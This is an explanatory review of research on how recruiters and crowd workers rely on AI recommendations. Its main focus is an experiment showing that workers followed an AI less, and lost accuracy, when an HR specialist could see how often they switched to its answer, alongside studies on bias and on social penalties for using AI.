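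Recruiters who saw the report clearly used it. In the first experiment, the candidates they shortlisted had résumé scores 5.55 points lower on average but were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating on every skill. In the second experiment, the AI judged that about 21% of the people who completed the interview showed no proficiency in a required skill they had listed. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether candidates had shown a skill.

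This is evidence that the report is useful, but not that recruiters should follow it as closely as possible. Aka and colleagues did not separate the effect of the report's content from the effect of how much weight recruiters gave it. Recruiters might have done even better by following it more closely, or by questioning it more.

The benefit may also be smaller for senior jobs, where recruiters can already learn a lot from a candidate's long work history. Aka and colleagues used past data from the platform to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI's ratings raised the chance of ranking a passing candidate above a failing one from 62% to 79% for junior roles and from 78% to 86% for other roles.

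### Fair and biased recommendations

Relying on an AI can also change how fairly recruiters treat different groups. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) recruited 507 people who worked in the US technology industry, most of whom had been involved in hiring. Each evaluator gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of two men and two women who had applied for a real web developer job. The evaluators knew that their scores would affect who went forward.

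Evaluators who saw applicants' first names but no AI score gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. A group that did not see names rated men and women equally, which suggests that knowing the applicant's gender caused the gap. A third group saw names and a score from an AI that had rated men and women about equally. In that group, the gap was 1.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

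These evaluators relied on the AI a good deal. The average rating was 73 among those who didn't see the AI's score and 56 among those who did. The AI's own average was 31, so ratings moved about 40% of the way towards the AI's. That is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.4, although it compares different groups of people.

The evidence that the AI score reduced the average gender gap in ratings is only suggestive. After adjusting for applicants' characteristics, Avery and colleagues estimate that women's ratings were 3.0 points lower than men's without the AI score and 0.4 points lower with it. Given the standard errors, this 2.6-point change could be due to chance. The change was larger among the highest ratings, which matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile, women's ratings were 3.0 points lower than men's without the AI score and 4.6 points higher with it.

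An AI that favours one group can lead evaluators to favour that group too. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the University of Washington's account of people mirroring biased recommendations. The 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four had similarly good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant completed four of these scenarios, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The analysis covers 1,526 scenarios.

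Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick both candidates from one racial group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, they picked both White candidates 49% of the time, whether they had no AI or neutral recommendations. When the AI recommended only the two White candidates, participants picked both 90% of the time. When it recommended only the two candidates from the other group, they picked both White candidates 9% of the time.

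Participants also reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost completely. When White candidates received about 74% of the recommendations, participants favoured them 75% of the time. They measurably resisted the AI's preference only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly.

These figures may overstate how much recruiters would follow a biased AI when applicants clearly differ. Participants had little time to choose among four equally good candidates, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. They also saw each level of bias only once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who used the same software every day might notice one, or might stop checking the recommendations.

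Hiring experience didn't appear to protect people. Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening the résumés. This seemed to make them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

In both experiments, people's decisions moved towards the AI's pattern, which meant fairer ratings with an even-handed AI and more discrimination with a biased one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruitment, suggests that this isn't inevitable. It analysed 58,765 jobs at the Danish recruitment agency Jobindex, where recruiters could look at a list of candidates from an AI before searching the database themselves. It divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available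 men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

Recruiters who looked at the AI's list contacted women and men more equally than either recruiters or the AI did alone. The ratio was 0.85 when recruiters looked at the list and 0.81 when they skipped it. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have lowered it to about 0.70. Most of the improvement came from candidates recruiters found in their own searches after viewing the list, for whom the ratio was 0.88.

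However, recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The jobs in the two groups may therefore have differed in how many suitable women were available. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list improved the later searches, but confirming this would require a randomised experiment.

### What counts as a good hiring decision

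The studies define a better result in different ways, and each measure leaves out something that an employer might care about.

| Study | What counted as a better result | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Workers stay longer | How well they do the job |
| Aka and colleagues | Shortlisted candidates pass a final interview | Performance after hiring |
| Dell’Acqua | Decisions match applicants' tested maths ability | Every other qualification |
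| Chen and colleagues | Decisions match a formula | Whether the formula resembles a real job |
| McLaughlin and Spiess | Players hire the applicants the game defines as good | Whether the game resembles real hiring |
| Avery and colleagues | Men and women get similar ratings | Whether the ratings predict performance |
| Wilson and colleagues | Choices do not favour a racial group | Differences in ability, since candidates were equally qualified |
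| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters contact equal shares of women and men | How well candidates suit the job |

These results can't be put on one scale. Converting a 17.5-point rise in interview passes into extra days in the job would require knowing how well the interview predicts who will stay. Workers in Almog's image-labelling experiment lost accuracy when an observer could see their reliance on AI, but a wrongly labelled image has no fixed equivalent in bad hires.

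Studies that report the percentage of correct decisions don't always count the same decisions. Dell'Acqua counted every decision, so rejecting a good applicant lowered a recruiter's score. Aka and colleagues counted only shortlisted candidates, so a recruiter could score well while rejecting many people who would have passed.

A single decision can also be good by one measure and bad by another. A participant who followed the biased AI in the résumé experiment chose candidates as qualified as any others, but treated one racial group unfairly. An employer that tracked only the quality of the people it interviewed would not have noticed the unfairness. A call-centre worker who handles more calls than anyone else but leaves after a month is a good hire by output and a bad one by tenure.

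Measuring several outcomes for the same hires would show such conflicts. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Jabarian and Henkel did this in a randomised study of an AI that interviews job applicants by voice. They recorded job offers, job starts, retention and productivity. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

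## A field experiment in which an HR specialist could see how often workers followed the AI

An employer that logs how its recruiters use AI may wonder whether they use it differently when a manager can read the log. Comparing firms that check such logs with firms that don't would not answer this, because the firms probably differ in other ways. Research on judges that Almog cites has a similar problem, because public scrutiny of the judges rose around the time of their re-election, when their incentives also changed.

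Almog therefore randomly varied how visible workers' reliance on the AI was in a real job. In July 2025, Almog posted a half-hour image-labelling job on Upwork under the company name BuildingAI and hired 450 freelancers, one of whom later withdrew their data. All lived in the United States and had done similar work on the platform. The freelancers were the decision-makers, and the observer was an HR specialist whose scores would influence which of them got a second job at twice the pay.

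Every worker knew that the recommendations came from an AI that was right 85% of the time, so the groups differed only in whether the HR specialist could see how often workers followed the recommendations.

### One round of the task

In each of 50 rounds, the worker saw a blurred photograph and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, oven or truck. The AI's answer then appeared. If the two answers matched, the worker moved on to the next image. If they differed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

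After seeing the AI's suggestion, workers could only keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. A worker who had chosen "dog", saw the AI suggest "bear" and then realised the animal was a cat could not change the answer to "cat". This rule gave workers a reason to think carefully about their first answer.

The photographs and the AI came from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), in which 145 people and five image-recognition models classified 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion. People and models made different mistakes. At least four of the five models misclassified some photographs that all six human raters labelled correctly and confidently, while the models correctly classified others that the people got wrong.

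Almog used 80 of these photographs, all at the two highest levels of distortion, and chose the model that seemed to complement human judgement best. The instructions warned workers that the AI might do well on images people find difficult but miss some easy ones. The warning was true, and Almog included it so that workers would not lose trust in the AI after one obvious mistake, as people did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

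### What the HR specialist would see

Almog assigned workers at random to three groups and told each worker what the HR specialist would learn about them:

| Group | Workers | What the HR specialist would see |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 150 | Share of final answers that were right |
| Visible | 150 | The same, plus how often the worker switched to the AI's answer |
| Visible with reassurance | 149 | The same as the visible group, after an assurance that all the candidates had good records on Upwork |

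The specialist scored the workers only after all of them had finished, so any difference in how the groups worked came from what workers expected the specialist to see, not from how the specialist treated them.

All the workers also read that the specialist would judge only who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI help. This removed an obvious reason to avoid the AI, which is that an employer filling a job without AI might sensibly prefer someone who does well unaided. In every group, the specialist could also see each worker's final accuracy, so a worker who used the AI well would have good results to show.

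The private group's reliance on the AI was hidden only from the specialist. The company still had every answer, and the two-step task made that obvious to workers. The experiment therefore compares workers whose switch rate the company shared with the specialist to workers whose switch rate it could calculate but would not share. Workers who thought nobody was keeping a record might have followed the AI even more than the private group did.

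### The chance of a second job

The job paid a fixed $10, with no bonus for right answers. The incentive was a second half-hour job for $20, which workers knew the company would offer to 30% of them.

The specialist gave each worker a score from 0 to 100. Almog ranked the scores within each group and divided them into ten equal bands, or deciles, with 10 the highest. The chance of an offer was then:

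chance of an offer = 0.2 + 0.02 × decile

A worker in the bottom decile had a 22% chance, compared with 40% for one in the top decile. Workers accepted 135 of Almog's 140 offers within a week, which suggests that they valued the second job.

Under this rule, moving up one decile added only two percentage points to the chance of a $20 job, worth 40 cents on average. But workers didn't know the formula and had read that the company wanted to invite back its top performers, guided by the specialist's feedback, so they probably thought the score mattered more than it did. Almog left a large part of the decision to luck so that the workers who returned would not all be top performers.

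Fixing offers at 30% also helps to rule out the explanation that workers avoided the AI because they feared that relying on it would show the company how little it needed them. The number of places did not depend on how much they used the AI, so they had more reason to think about how they compared with one another than about whether the AI would replace them.

### Less switching and lower accuracy

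Workers switched to the AI's answer less often when the specialist would see it, and their final answers were less accurate. The two visible groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them for the main comparison:

| Measure | Private | Visible | Difference (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate over all rounds | 30.5% | 26.2% | −4.3 points (−7.0 to −1.6) |
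| Switch rate over disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% | −8.0 points (−12.3 to −3.7) |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% | +0.8 points (−1.6 to 3.2) |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% | −2.7 points (−4.3 to −1.1) |
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | +2.1 seconds (−0.1 to 4.3) |
| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds | −0.7 seconds (−1.8 to 0.4) |

Over 50 rounds, workers in the private group switched about 15 times on average. Those in the visible groups switched about 13 times and ended with between one and two fewer right answers. The effects stayed about the same size from the first ten rounds to the last ten.

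Roughly 3.8 points of the 4.3-point fall over all rounds came from workers being less willing to switch when they disagreed with the AI. Little of the fall came from workers agreeing with the AI more often before seeing its advice. The rates in the table imply that first answers differed from the AI's in about 48% of rounds in the private group and 47% in the visible groups.

Workers in the visible groups spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, though the evidence for this is borderline. They may have been trying harder to get the answer right by themselves, but their first answers were about as accurate as the private group's. Their lower final accuracy therefore came from the second step, where accuracy rose by 20.3 points, compared with 23.8 in the private group.

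Every worker became more accurate with the AI's help, but most were still less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 85%. Almog counts the workers who beat the AI as successful collaborators. They made up 24.7% of the private group and 18.5% of the visible groups, a drop Almog describes as losing one successful collaborator in four.

That figure is much less certain than the fall in average accuracy. With groups of this size, the 6.2-point difference has a confidence interval from about −2 to 14 points, so it could be due to chance. Luck also strongly affects who beats the AI in only 50 rounds. A worker with a 79% chance of being right in each round would still have about a one-in-seven chance of getting 43 or more right, which is enough to beat 85%.

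### Which switches workers gave up

Less switching did not have to lower accuracy. As the example of the 100 pairs of applicants showed, people who follow less advice do better if most of the advice they reject is wrong. Almog ran a simulation to test whether workers in the visible groups had rejected mostly wrong advice.

Visibility had lowered the switch rate by about 14%, from 30.5% to 26.2%. Almog simulated the same drop in the private group by restoring the first answers for a random 14% of its switches. This lowered the group's accuracy gain from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the visible groups' actual gain of 20.3.

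Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. A worker's accuracy can only change in rounds where the worker switches, so removing a random 14% of switches should remove about 14% of the gain:

23.8 × 0.86 ≈ 20.5 points

Being watched made workers follow the AI less without making them more selective about when to follow it. The switches that the visible groups gave up were about as valuable as the private group's average switch. If the visible groups had mostly given up switches to wrong answers, their gain would have fallen by less than it did, or even risen.

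The match with a random process applies only to the switches they gave up. Workers in all the groups could tell good advice from bad to some extent, because they gained more than they would have by following the AI at random. Switching in every disagreement would have taken the private group from 55.3% to the AI's 85%, a gain of 29.7 points. Switching in a random 64% of disagreements would have gained 64% of that, or 19.0 points, but the group gained 23.8. The visible groups gained 20.3 points, compared with 16.2 for random switching at their rate, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

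Random overriding is also a fairly low standard, because workers who want to switch less often could start by keeping the initial answers they feel surest about. Those answers are more likely to be right, so keeping them should reduce accuracy less than undoing switches at random. Workers in Almog's model of the task do this. The results show no sign that actual workers lost less accuracy than they would have by overriding at random, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

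Comparing rounds in which workers switched with rounds in which they didn't supports the same conclusion. Workers in the visible groups were right about as often as those in the private group when they switched, but less often than those in the private group when they kept their first answer. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Almog took this as a possible sign of worse judgement. The March 2026 version offers a simpler explanation, that people who are reluctant to switch will keep more wrong first answers.

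### Reassuring the HR specialist

Workers might worry about seeming dependent on AI mainly because the specialist knows little else about them. Almog tested this with the third group, whose instructions said the specialist already knew that all the candidates had passed careful screening and had solid records on Upwork. The workers had read at the start that the company chose them for their records, so the message changed only what they thought the specialist knew.

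Almog expected the reassurance to remove part of the effect of being watched. It made no detectable difference:

| Change from the private group | Visible | Visible with reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate over all rounds | −4.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Switch rate over disagreements | −8.0 points | −8.1 points |
| Final accuracy | −2.8 points | −2.6 points |

Workers seem to have read the message, because the group whose screen included it spent the longest on that screen. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less.

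The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from the reassurance. The reported test of the difference between the two visible groups (p = 0.67) implies a margin of error of nearly three percentage points on the switch rate, so the reassurance could have prevented up to half of the four-point fall.

Almog designed the message to imitate a longer working relationship, in which an employer already knows how good a worker is. But the specialist learned that all the candidates had good records, which did not help any of them stand out, and only three in ten would get a second job. A recruiter whose manager has seen years of their good hires has an advantage over colleagues and might worry less about a high switch rate, but the experiment did not test the effect of such an advantage.

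### Whether some workers responded more than others

Almog found no evidence that the effects on switching or accuracy depended on workers' gender, ethnicity or education. The effects were also similar for workers with different past earnings and numbers of completed jobs on Upwork, so experienced freelancers seem to have reacted much like those with little history there. Comparisons between subgroups are less precise than the main results, however.

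A companion experiment produced a similar average effect but a different pattern among subgroups. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave the same task to 220 US residents on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They earned $7, plus $5 if one randomly chosen final answer was right. Everyone then had a video call of a minute or two with Almog to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that Almog would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

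These participants' earnings did not depend on the impression they made. Those who expected the review still switched less often, in 39.5% of all rounds compared with 44.0% for the others, and their final accuracy was lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Accuracy fell by the same amount as on Upwork, which makes it less likely that the Upwork result was due to chance. However, avoiding the AI cost each participant only about 14 cents on average, which is 2.7% of the $5 bonus.

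In the companion experiment, the review reduced switching only among participants who were not white. Their switch rate fell by 9.6 points more than that of white participants. If this pattern were general, making reliance visible would put some groups of workers at a disadvantage. But the analysis was exploratory and included only about 84 participants who were not white. The Upwork experiment included more than 200 such workers and found no difference by ethnicity, so its result deserves more weight for now.

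### From labelling images to choosing candidates

The workers, the job and the chance of more work in the Upwork experiment were real, but the task did not involve choosing between people. Every photograph had a known right answer, so the specialist could see exactly how accurate each worker was. A manager usually can't measure a recruiter's accuracy this way.

Almog argues that the effect could be larger in ordinary workplaces, where managers judge people on more than accuracy and tasks are less clearly defined. This is plausible, because a manager who can't tell whether decisions are right may pay more attention to how the recruiter made them. But recruiters in ordinary workplaces can also explain their decisions, for example by pointing to a project on a résumé that justified following the AI, which could make the effect smaller. The Upwork workers couldn't explain theirs, and the experiment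 can't show which difference matters more.

Extra effort may also be more useful in hiring. Almog deliberately chose a task in which trying harder achieves little. In the companion experiment, people who spent longer on an image were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A recruiter who spends longer on an application may notice something a quick reading would miss. If being watched makes recruiters read more carefully, better first choices could offset some of the harm from following the AI less.

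The job also took only half an hour, and workers did the labelling for a stranger who would see only an anonymous profile. The effect lasted through all 50 rounds, but that is little evidence of what would happen over months. Recruiters might stop thinking about the log, or they might learn from their manager's reactions whether a high switch rate harms them.

The accuracy result depends heavily on how good the AI was. No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, partly because Almog used the most distorted photographs. In the original study by Steyvers and colleagues, some versions of the model Almog used did better than people at high levels of distortion. With an AI this strong, forgoing a typical switch to its answer is almost bound to lower a worker's accuracy.

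The same drop in reliance would reduce accuracy less with a weaker AI. In the earlier example, the recruiter alone gets 60 of 100 pairs of applicants right and the AI gets 80. If the recruiter's switch rate when the two disagreed fell by 8 percentage points, with the dropped switches picked at random, the recruiter would make 1.6 fewer right choices per hundred pairs. The same fall would make no difference to accuracy if the AI were as accurate as the recruiter, and would improve it if the AI were less accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visibility reduces reliance than that it makes decisions worse.

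When the AI is better than everyone at a task, it is also unclear why a person should make the final decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can then improve simply by always following the AI. On Upwork, doing so would have given workers a score of 85%, higher than the average in any group. People and AI can help each other more when they are about equally good. When Steyvers and colleagues combined answers statistically, pairing a person with a model beat both two people and two models only if the person and the model had similar accuracy. Almog's experiment doesn't show how visibility affects decisions in that situation, where a person's judgement about when to override the AI matters most.

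Finally, Almog counted reliance only when a worker changed an answer. Suppose two workers switch to the AI's answer every time they disagree with it, one in 20 of the 50 rounds and the other in 30. Both end up with the AI's answer in every round, so they are equally accurate, but the specialist sees switch rates of 40% and 60%. The second worker looks more dependent on the AI only because their first answers matched the AI's less often.

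Recruitment software that shows its recommendation from the start creates a different problem, because a log of final choices includes every agreement with the AI. To look independent, a recruiter would have to reject some applicants whom both the recruiter and the AI thought were best. The Upwork workers never faced that choice, so the experiment can't show how often recruiters would reject such applicants.

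## Why people follow AI less when watched, and whether observers penalise it

Workers on Upwork switched to the AI's answer less often when an HR specialist could see their switch rate, and this lowered their accuracy. They did so even though the specialist could also see their accuracy and had been told to judge only that. In Almog's simple model of this behaviour, workers expect each switch to lower the specialist's opinion of them slightly, so they switch only when the likely gain in accuracy outweighs that.

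### How an expected penalty changes the decision

Suppose a worker thinks a blurred photograph shows a dog and the AI's answer is a bear. The worker's answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the AI's has a probability *k*. Switching changes the chance of a right answer by *k* − *p*, so a worker who cares only about accuracy follows this rule:

switch when *p* ≤ *k*

If the specialist can also see the switch rate, switching may affect the worker's score in a second way. Let *L* be the penalty the worker expects for each switch, measured in right answers. If *L* is 0.1, ten switches cost as much as one wrong answer. Switching is now worthwhile only if it improves the chance of a right answer by at least *L*:

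switch when *p* ≤ *k* − *L*

For example, a worker who is 60% sure of "dog" raises their chance of being right by 25 percentage points by switching to an AI that is right 85% of the time. That worker will switch if *L* is 0.1, but not if it is 0.36.

Any penalty lowers accuracy in this model, because workers reject the AI's answer when *p* is between *k* − *L* and *k*, even though it is more likely to be right than their own. A reward for using AI would also lower accuracy, because workers would sometimes switch to the AI's answer when their own was more likely to be right.

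A small penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, because the first switches a worker gives up are those where the two answers are almost equally likely to be right. As the penalty grows, the worker gives up more switches, and each one given up lowers accuracy more on average. If workers' confidence is spread evenly over the relevant range, doubling the penalty roughly quadruples the loss of accuracy.

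### How workers scored one another

Almog also put some of the workers in the specialist's position. When they returned for the second job, 93 workers from the visible groups scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100. Each profile showed a worker's final accuracy and switch rate in the first job. Each scorer would be paired with one of these workers, more likely one they had ranked highly. They had a reason to choose well because they earned $0.25 for every right answer their partner gave in the second job.

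On average, a profile's score rose by 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points for each percentage point of switch rate. By these weights, a worker who was right 80% of the time and switched in 20% of rounds would outscore one who was right 90% of the time and switched in 60%. When Almog analysed each scorer separately, 69 of the 93 penalised a higher switch rate by a statistically significant amount, and one rewarded it by a statistically significant amount.

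If workers expected the specialist to score profiles as they did, *L* is 0.36, and the highest confidence at which they would still switch falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

Those two numbers are only an illustration, because the AI was right less than 85% of the time when it disagreed with a worker. The private group's results imply that the AI was right in 69% to 81% of disagreements, depending on how often the worker and the AI gave the same wrong answer. The workers' own answers were right in only 6% to 19% of disagreements, so switching was usually a much better choice than the model's figures suggest.

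A penalty of 0.36 also seems too small to explain the workers' loss of accuracy. Workers who judged their own chances correctly would skip a switch only if it raised their chance of being right by 36 percentage points or less. But workers in the visible groups made about 4.3 fewer switches per 100 rounds and gave 2.7 fewer right answers, so each missing switch lowered their chance of being right by more than 60 points on average. They may have expected a harsher penalty than they later gave others, or been too sure of their first answers. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and Almog does not report how confident workers were in each answer.

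The setup may also have prompted the scorers to apply the penalty. At the end of the first job, the company had reminded everyone in the visible groups that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers. The profiles also contained only two numbers, so scorers may have assumed both should count.

### Whether the penalty is rational

The scorers wanted a partner who would be accurate with the same AI's help. If they had known each worker's true accuracy, it would not have mattered how often the worker switched. But the profiles showed accuracy over only 50 rounds, which is partly luck. For a worker who is right 78% of the time in the long run, the standard error is:

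√(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.06

A worker who scored 80% could easily have a true accuracy of 74% or 86%. The switch rate might help a scorer guess whether the true accuracy is higher or lower than the score, but it isn't obvious whether a high rate is a good or a bad sign.

Suppose two workers both scored 80%, but one switched to the AI's answer much less often. That worker probably gave more right answers before seeing the AI's, and a scorer might reasonably expect this skill to last. But no worker was as accurate alone as the AI. Anyone who switched in every disagreement would be right about 85% of the time in the long run, which is better than most workers managed. A high switch rate might therefore predict better results next time.

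Data from the second job could show whether workers' earlier switch rates predicted their later accuracy, since 135 workers returned and labelled ten more images each, but Almog does not report this. The paper also doesn't give the HR specialist's scores, so we don't know whether workers were right to expect a penalty. It does show that people who had done the job themselves penalised others for relying on AI.

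Scorers who simply disliked heavy AI use could act on that feeling at little cost, even if doing so was a mistake. Choosing a partner who was ten percentage points less accurate meant losing about one right answer in ten rounds, or 25 cents.

### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

Weitzner (2024) shows in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* how it could be rational both for a manager to think less of people who follow an algorithm and for those people to override it. In the model, workers forecast which of two outcomes will occur. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and less skilled workers are less accurate. Workers know their own skill level, but their manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome, and workers want the manager to think they are highly skilled.

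Forecasts would be most accurate if less skilled workers always followed the algorithm and highly skilled ones always used their own judgement. But this arrangement can't last, because any override would then prove that a worker was highly skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong. Less skilled workers would start overriding the algorithm too.

As less skilled workers override the algorithm more often, overriding becomes weaker evidence of skill. It also remains risky for them, because their overrides are often wrong and the manager sees the outcome. In the model's equilibrium, they override the algorithm in some of the cases where they disagree with it, and would gain nothing by doing so more or less often.

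If half of a firm's recruiters are right 60% of the time, the other half 90%, and the algorithm 80%, Weitzner's equations imply that the less skilled recruiters follow the algorithm in only about 45% of their disagreements with it.

| Who decides, and how | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Recruiters without an algorithm | 75% |
| The algorithm alone | 80% |
| Recruiters who use the algorithm as well as possible | 85% |
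| Recruiters who want to look skilled | 79.5% |

Recruiters' concern for their reputation eliminates more than half of the improvement the algorithm could have brought. They end up slightly less accurate than the algorithm alone, even though half of them are better than it.

Almog assumes the penalty exists and models how people respond to it, while Weitzner models where a penalty could come from. But Weitzner's explanation fits the Upwork job poorly. It requires some workers to be better than the algorithm, and none were, although they may not have known that. Weitzner also expects the problem to be small when people make frequent decisions, because their employer can soon judge their skill from the results. The Upwork workers made 50 decisions in half an hour, and the specialist saw how accurate they were.

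Hiring is closer to the model in some ways, since a recruiter may make only a few important decisions a year and some recruiters may well be better than the software. In the model, though, the manager always finds out which forecast was right. A firm seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done, so it may never discover that a recruiter was wrong to override the software. That could make recruiters even more tempted to override it to look skilled.

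Weitzner considers one remedy, showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker. The manager then can't tell who has overridden it, so less skilled workers can follow it without harming their reputation. But the people who maintain the software need to see its forecasts, and the firm would be tempted to look at them too, because comparing them with workers' decisions would help it find out who is skilled. The firm could also guarantee workers a long-term wage whatever their performance, but that might attract mainly less skilled applicants.

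Hiding the forecast from workers until after they decide would not help, because less skilled workers would then rely on their own judgement every time, which is even less accurate than overriding the algorithm some of the time.

### What workers thought their AI use would suggest

A worker who switches often might seem lazy, unskilled or unsure of themselves. Almog used the public feedback that employers leave on Upwork profiles to find out which impression worried workers most. After the first job, workers chose whether the company's feedback would include a sentence praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the visible groups also learned that the feedback would mention whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

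| Trait that workers chose to advertise | Private group | Visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in their own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort was the most popular choice in every group, but the share of workers choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled when the feedback would mention AI use. Almog concludes that workers feared heavy reliance would make them look unsure of their judgement.

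A later questionnaire supports this. Almog asked 283 workers how important it was to show employers each of several traits. For work in general, they ranked effort first and confidence in their judgement last, but for work involving AI they ranked confidence in their judgement first.

The feedback exercise is better evidence of which trait workers wanted to defend than of whether they were worried, because the instructions for the visible groups raised the possible concerns of future employers and suggested using the sentence to address them. Some workers may also have had the opposite motive, choosing confidence in their judgement because they expected the feedback to describe them as light users of AI and the two descriptions went well together.

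Many workers didn't mind having their AI use disclosed. The university's ethics committee was concerned that the disclosure could harm workers, so Almog asked those in the visible groups whether they wanted the information left out. About 30% did, and the company then left it out for everyone.

### Reluctance when nothing is at stake

Workers on Upwork had a practical reason to care what the specialist thought, since the specialist's opinion affected their chance of a second job. People may also have *image concerns*: they care how their choices look to others, whether or not money depends on it. Almog's companion experiment tested whether these concerns alone reduce reliance on AI.

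Participants earned a bonus only for accuracy. Even so, those who expected the researcher to review their AI use in a video call switched to the AI's recommendation 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. The call followed a neutral script, and participants only had to listen.

Almog calculates from these results that the answers people kept instead of switching were right only about 25% of the time. Not switching therefore lowered accuracy on those answers by about 60 percentage points, similar to the loss on Upwork, even though nobody was going to score these participants.

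Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who expected only to hear about their bonus. Fewer of those expecting the review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's recommendations (38, compared with 55 in the other group). Some may have realised that they were turning down good advice, or they may have described their choices more modestly because they expected a review.

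Weitzner's model can't explain this result, because the participants had no career to protect and were unlikely to meet the researcher again. Discomfort at being judged seems a more natural explanation, though a few may have had practical worries, such as whether the researcher would approve their work on the recruitment website. If discomfort is the cause, recruiters might follow AI less when watched even if their employer assured them that using it would not affect their pay or promotion.

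The experiment may understate how common this discomfort is, because everyone had agreed to a video call before taking part. People who most dislike being observed probably chose not to join.

Only participants who were not white switched less when they expected the review, and this pattern did not appear in the larger Upwork experiment. Asian participants used the AI the most of any ethnic group when they expected no review and the least when they expected one, though these comparisons involve few people.

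### Other evidence that observers think less of AI users

Research on other kinds of work suggests that people have some reason to worry about being judged for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, as described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), people who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used an ordinary software dashboard.

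In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from an AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference. The comparison with a colleague's help shows that people weren't just penalising employees for needing help.

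The third experiment involved hiring. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to reject the candidate who did, while managers who often used it tended to prefer that candidate.

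These managers knew about a candidate's general habits but not how often the candidate had followed an AI's advice in the task. The result still suggests that the penalty depends on who is watching. A recruiter may have more reason to hide a high switch rate from a manager who never uses AI than from one who uses it daily.

In the fourth experiment, the penalty also depended on the task. People rated AI users as slightly more suitable than other candidates for jobs where AI was clearly useful, such as writing personalised emails, but less suitable for handwriting notes. Jessica Reif also told Dolan that none of the evaluators knew the people they were judging, so the penalty might be weaker for an employee with a reputation for hard work.

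People who admit to using AI face similar penalties. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including hiring managers and legal analysts. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that participants trusted others less after learning that those people had relied on AI. The loss of trust was only slightly smaller among participants who viewed technology positively.

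In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to assess identical code. Reviewers rated the software engineer's competence 9% lower when they thought the engineer had used AI. Because the code was identical, differences in its quality can't explain the lower ratings. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no such differences.

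Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people count small pictures in five grids for £0.20 per correct answer. Many could click a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then gave 491 other people £0.40 each, which they could keep or spend on reducing the first group's bonuses. Each penny spent reduced a bonus by five pence and brought the spender no benefit.

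On average, people destroyed about 36% of someone's bonus if that person had used the AI for all five grids, and about 10% if the person could have used it but didn't. The share rose steadily with the number of times the person had used the AI. Everyone they could punish had counted every grid correctly, so the punishment was not a response to poor results.

People paid only about seven pence to destroy 36% of a £1 bonus. They could do little with their money except keep it or harm someone, and they saw every level of AI use, which drew attention to the differences. Since people destroyed some money even when the other person had used no AI, the 26-point difference is the best measure of the penalty. It shows that some people disapproved enough to give up a little money.

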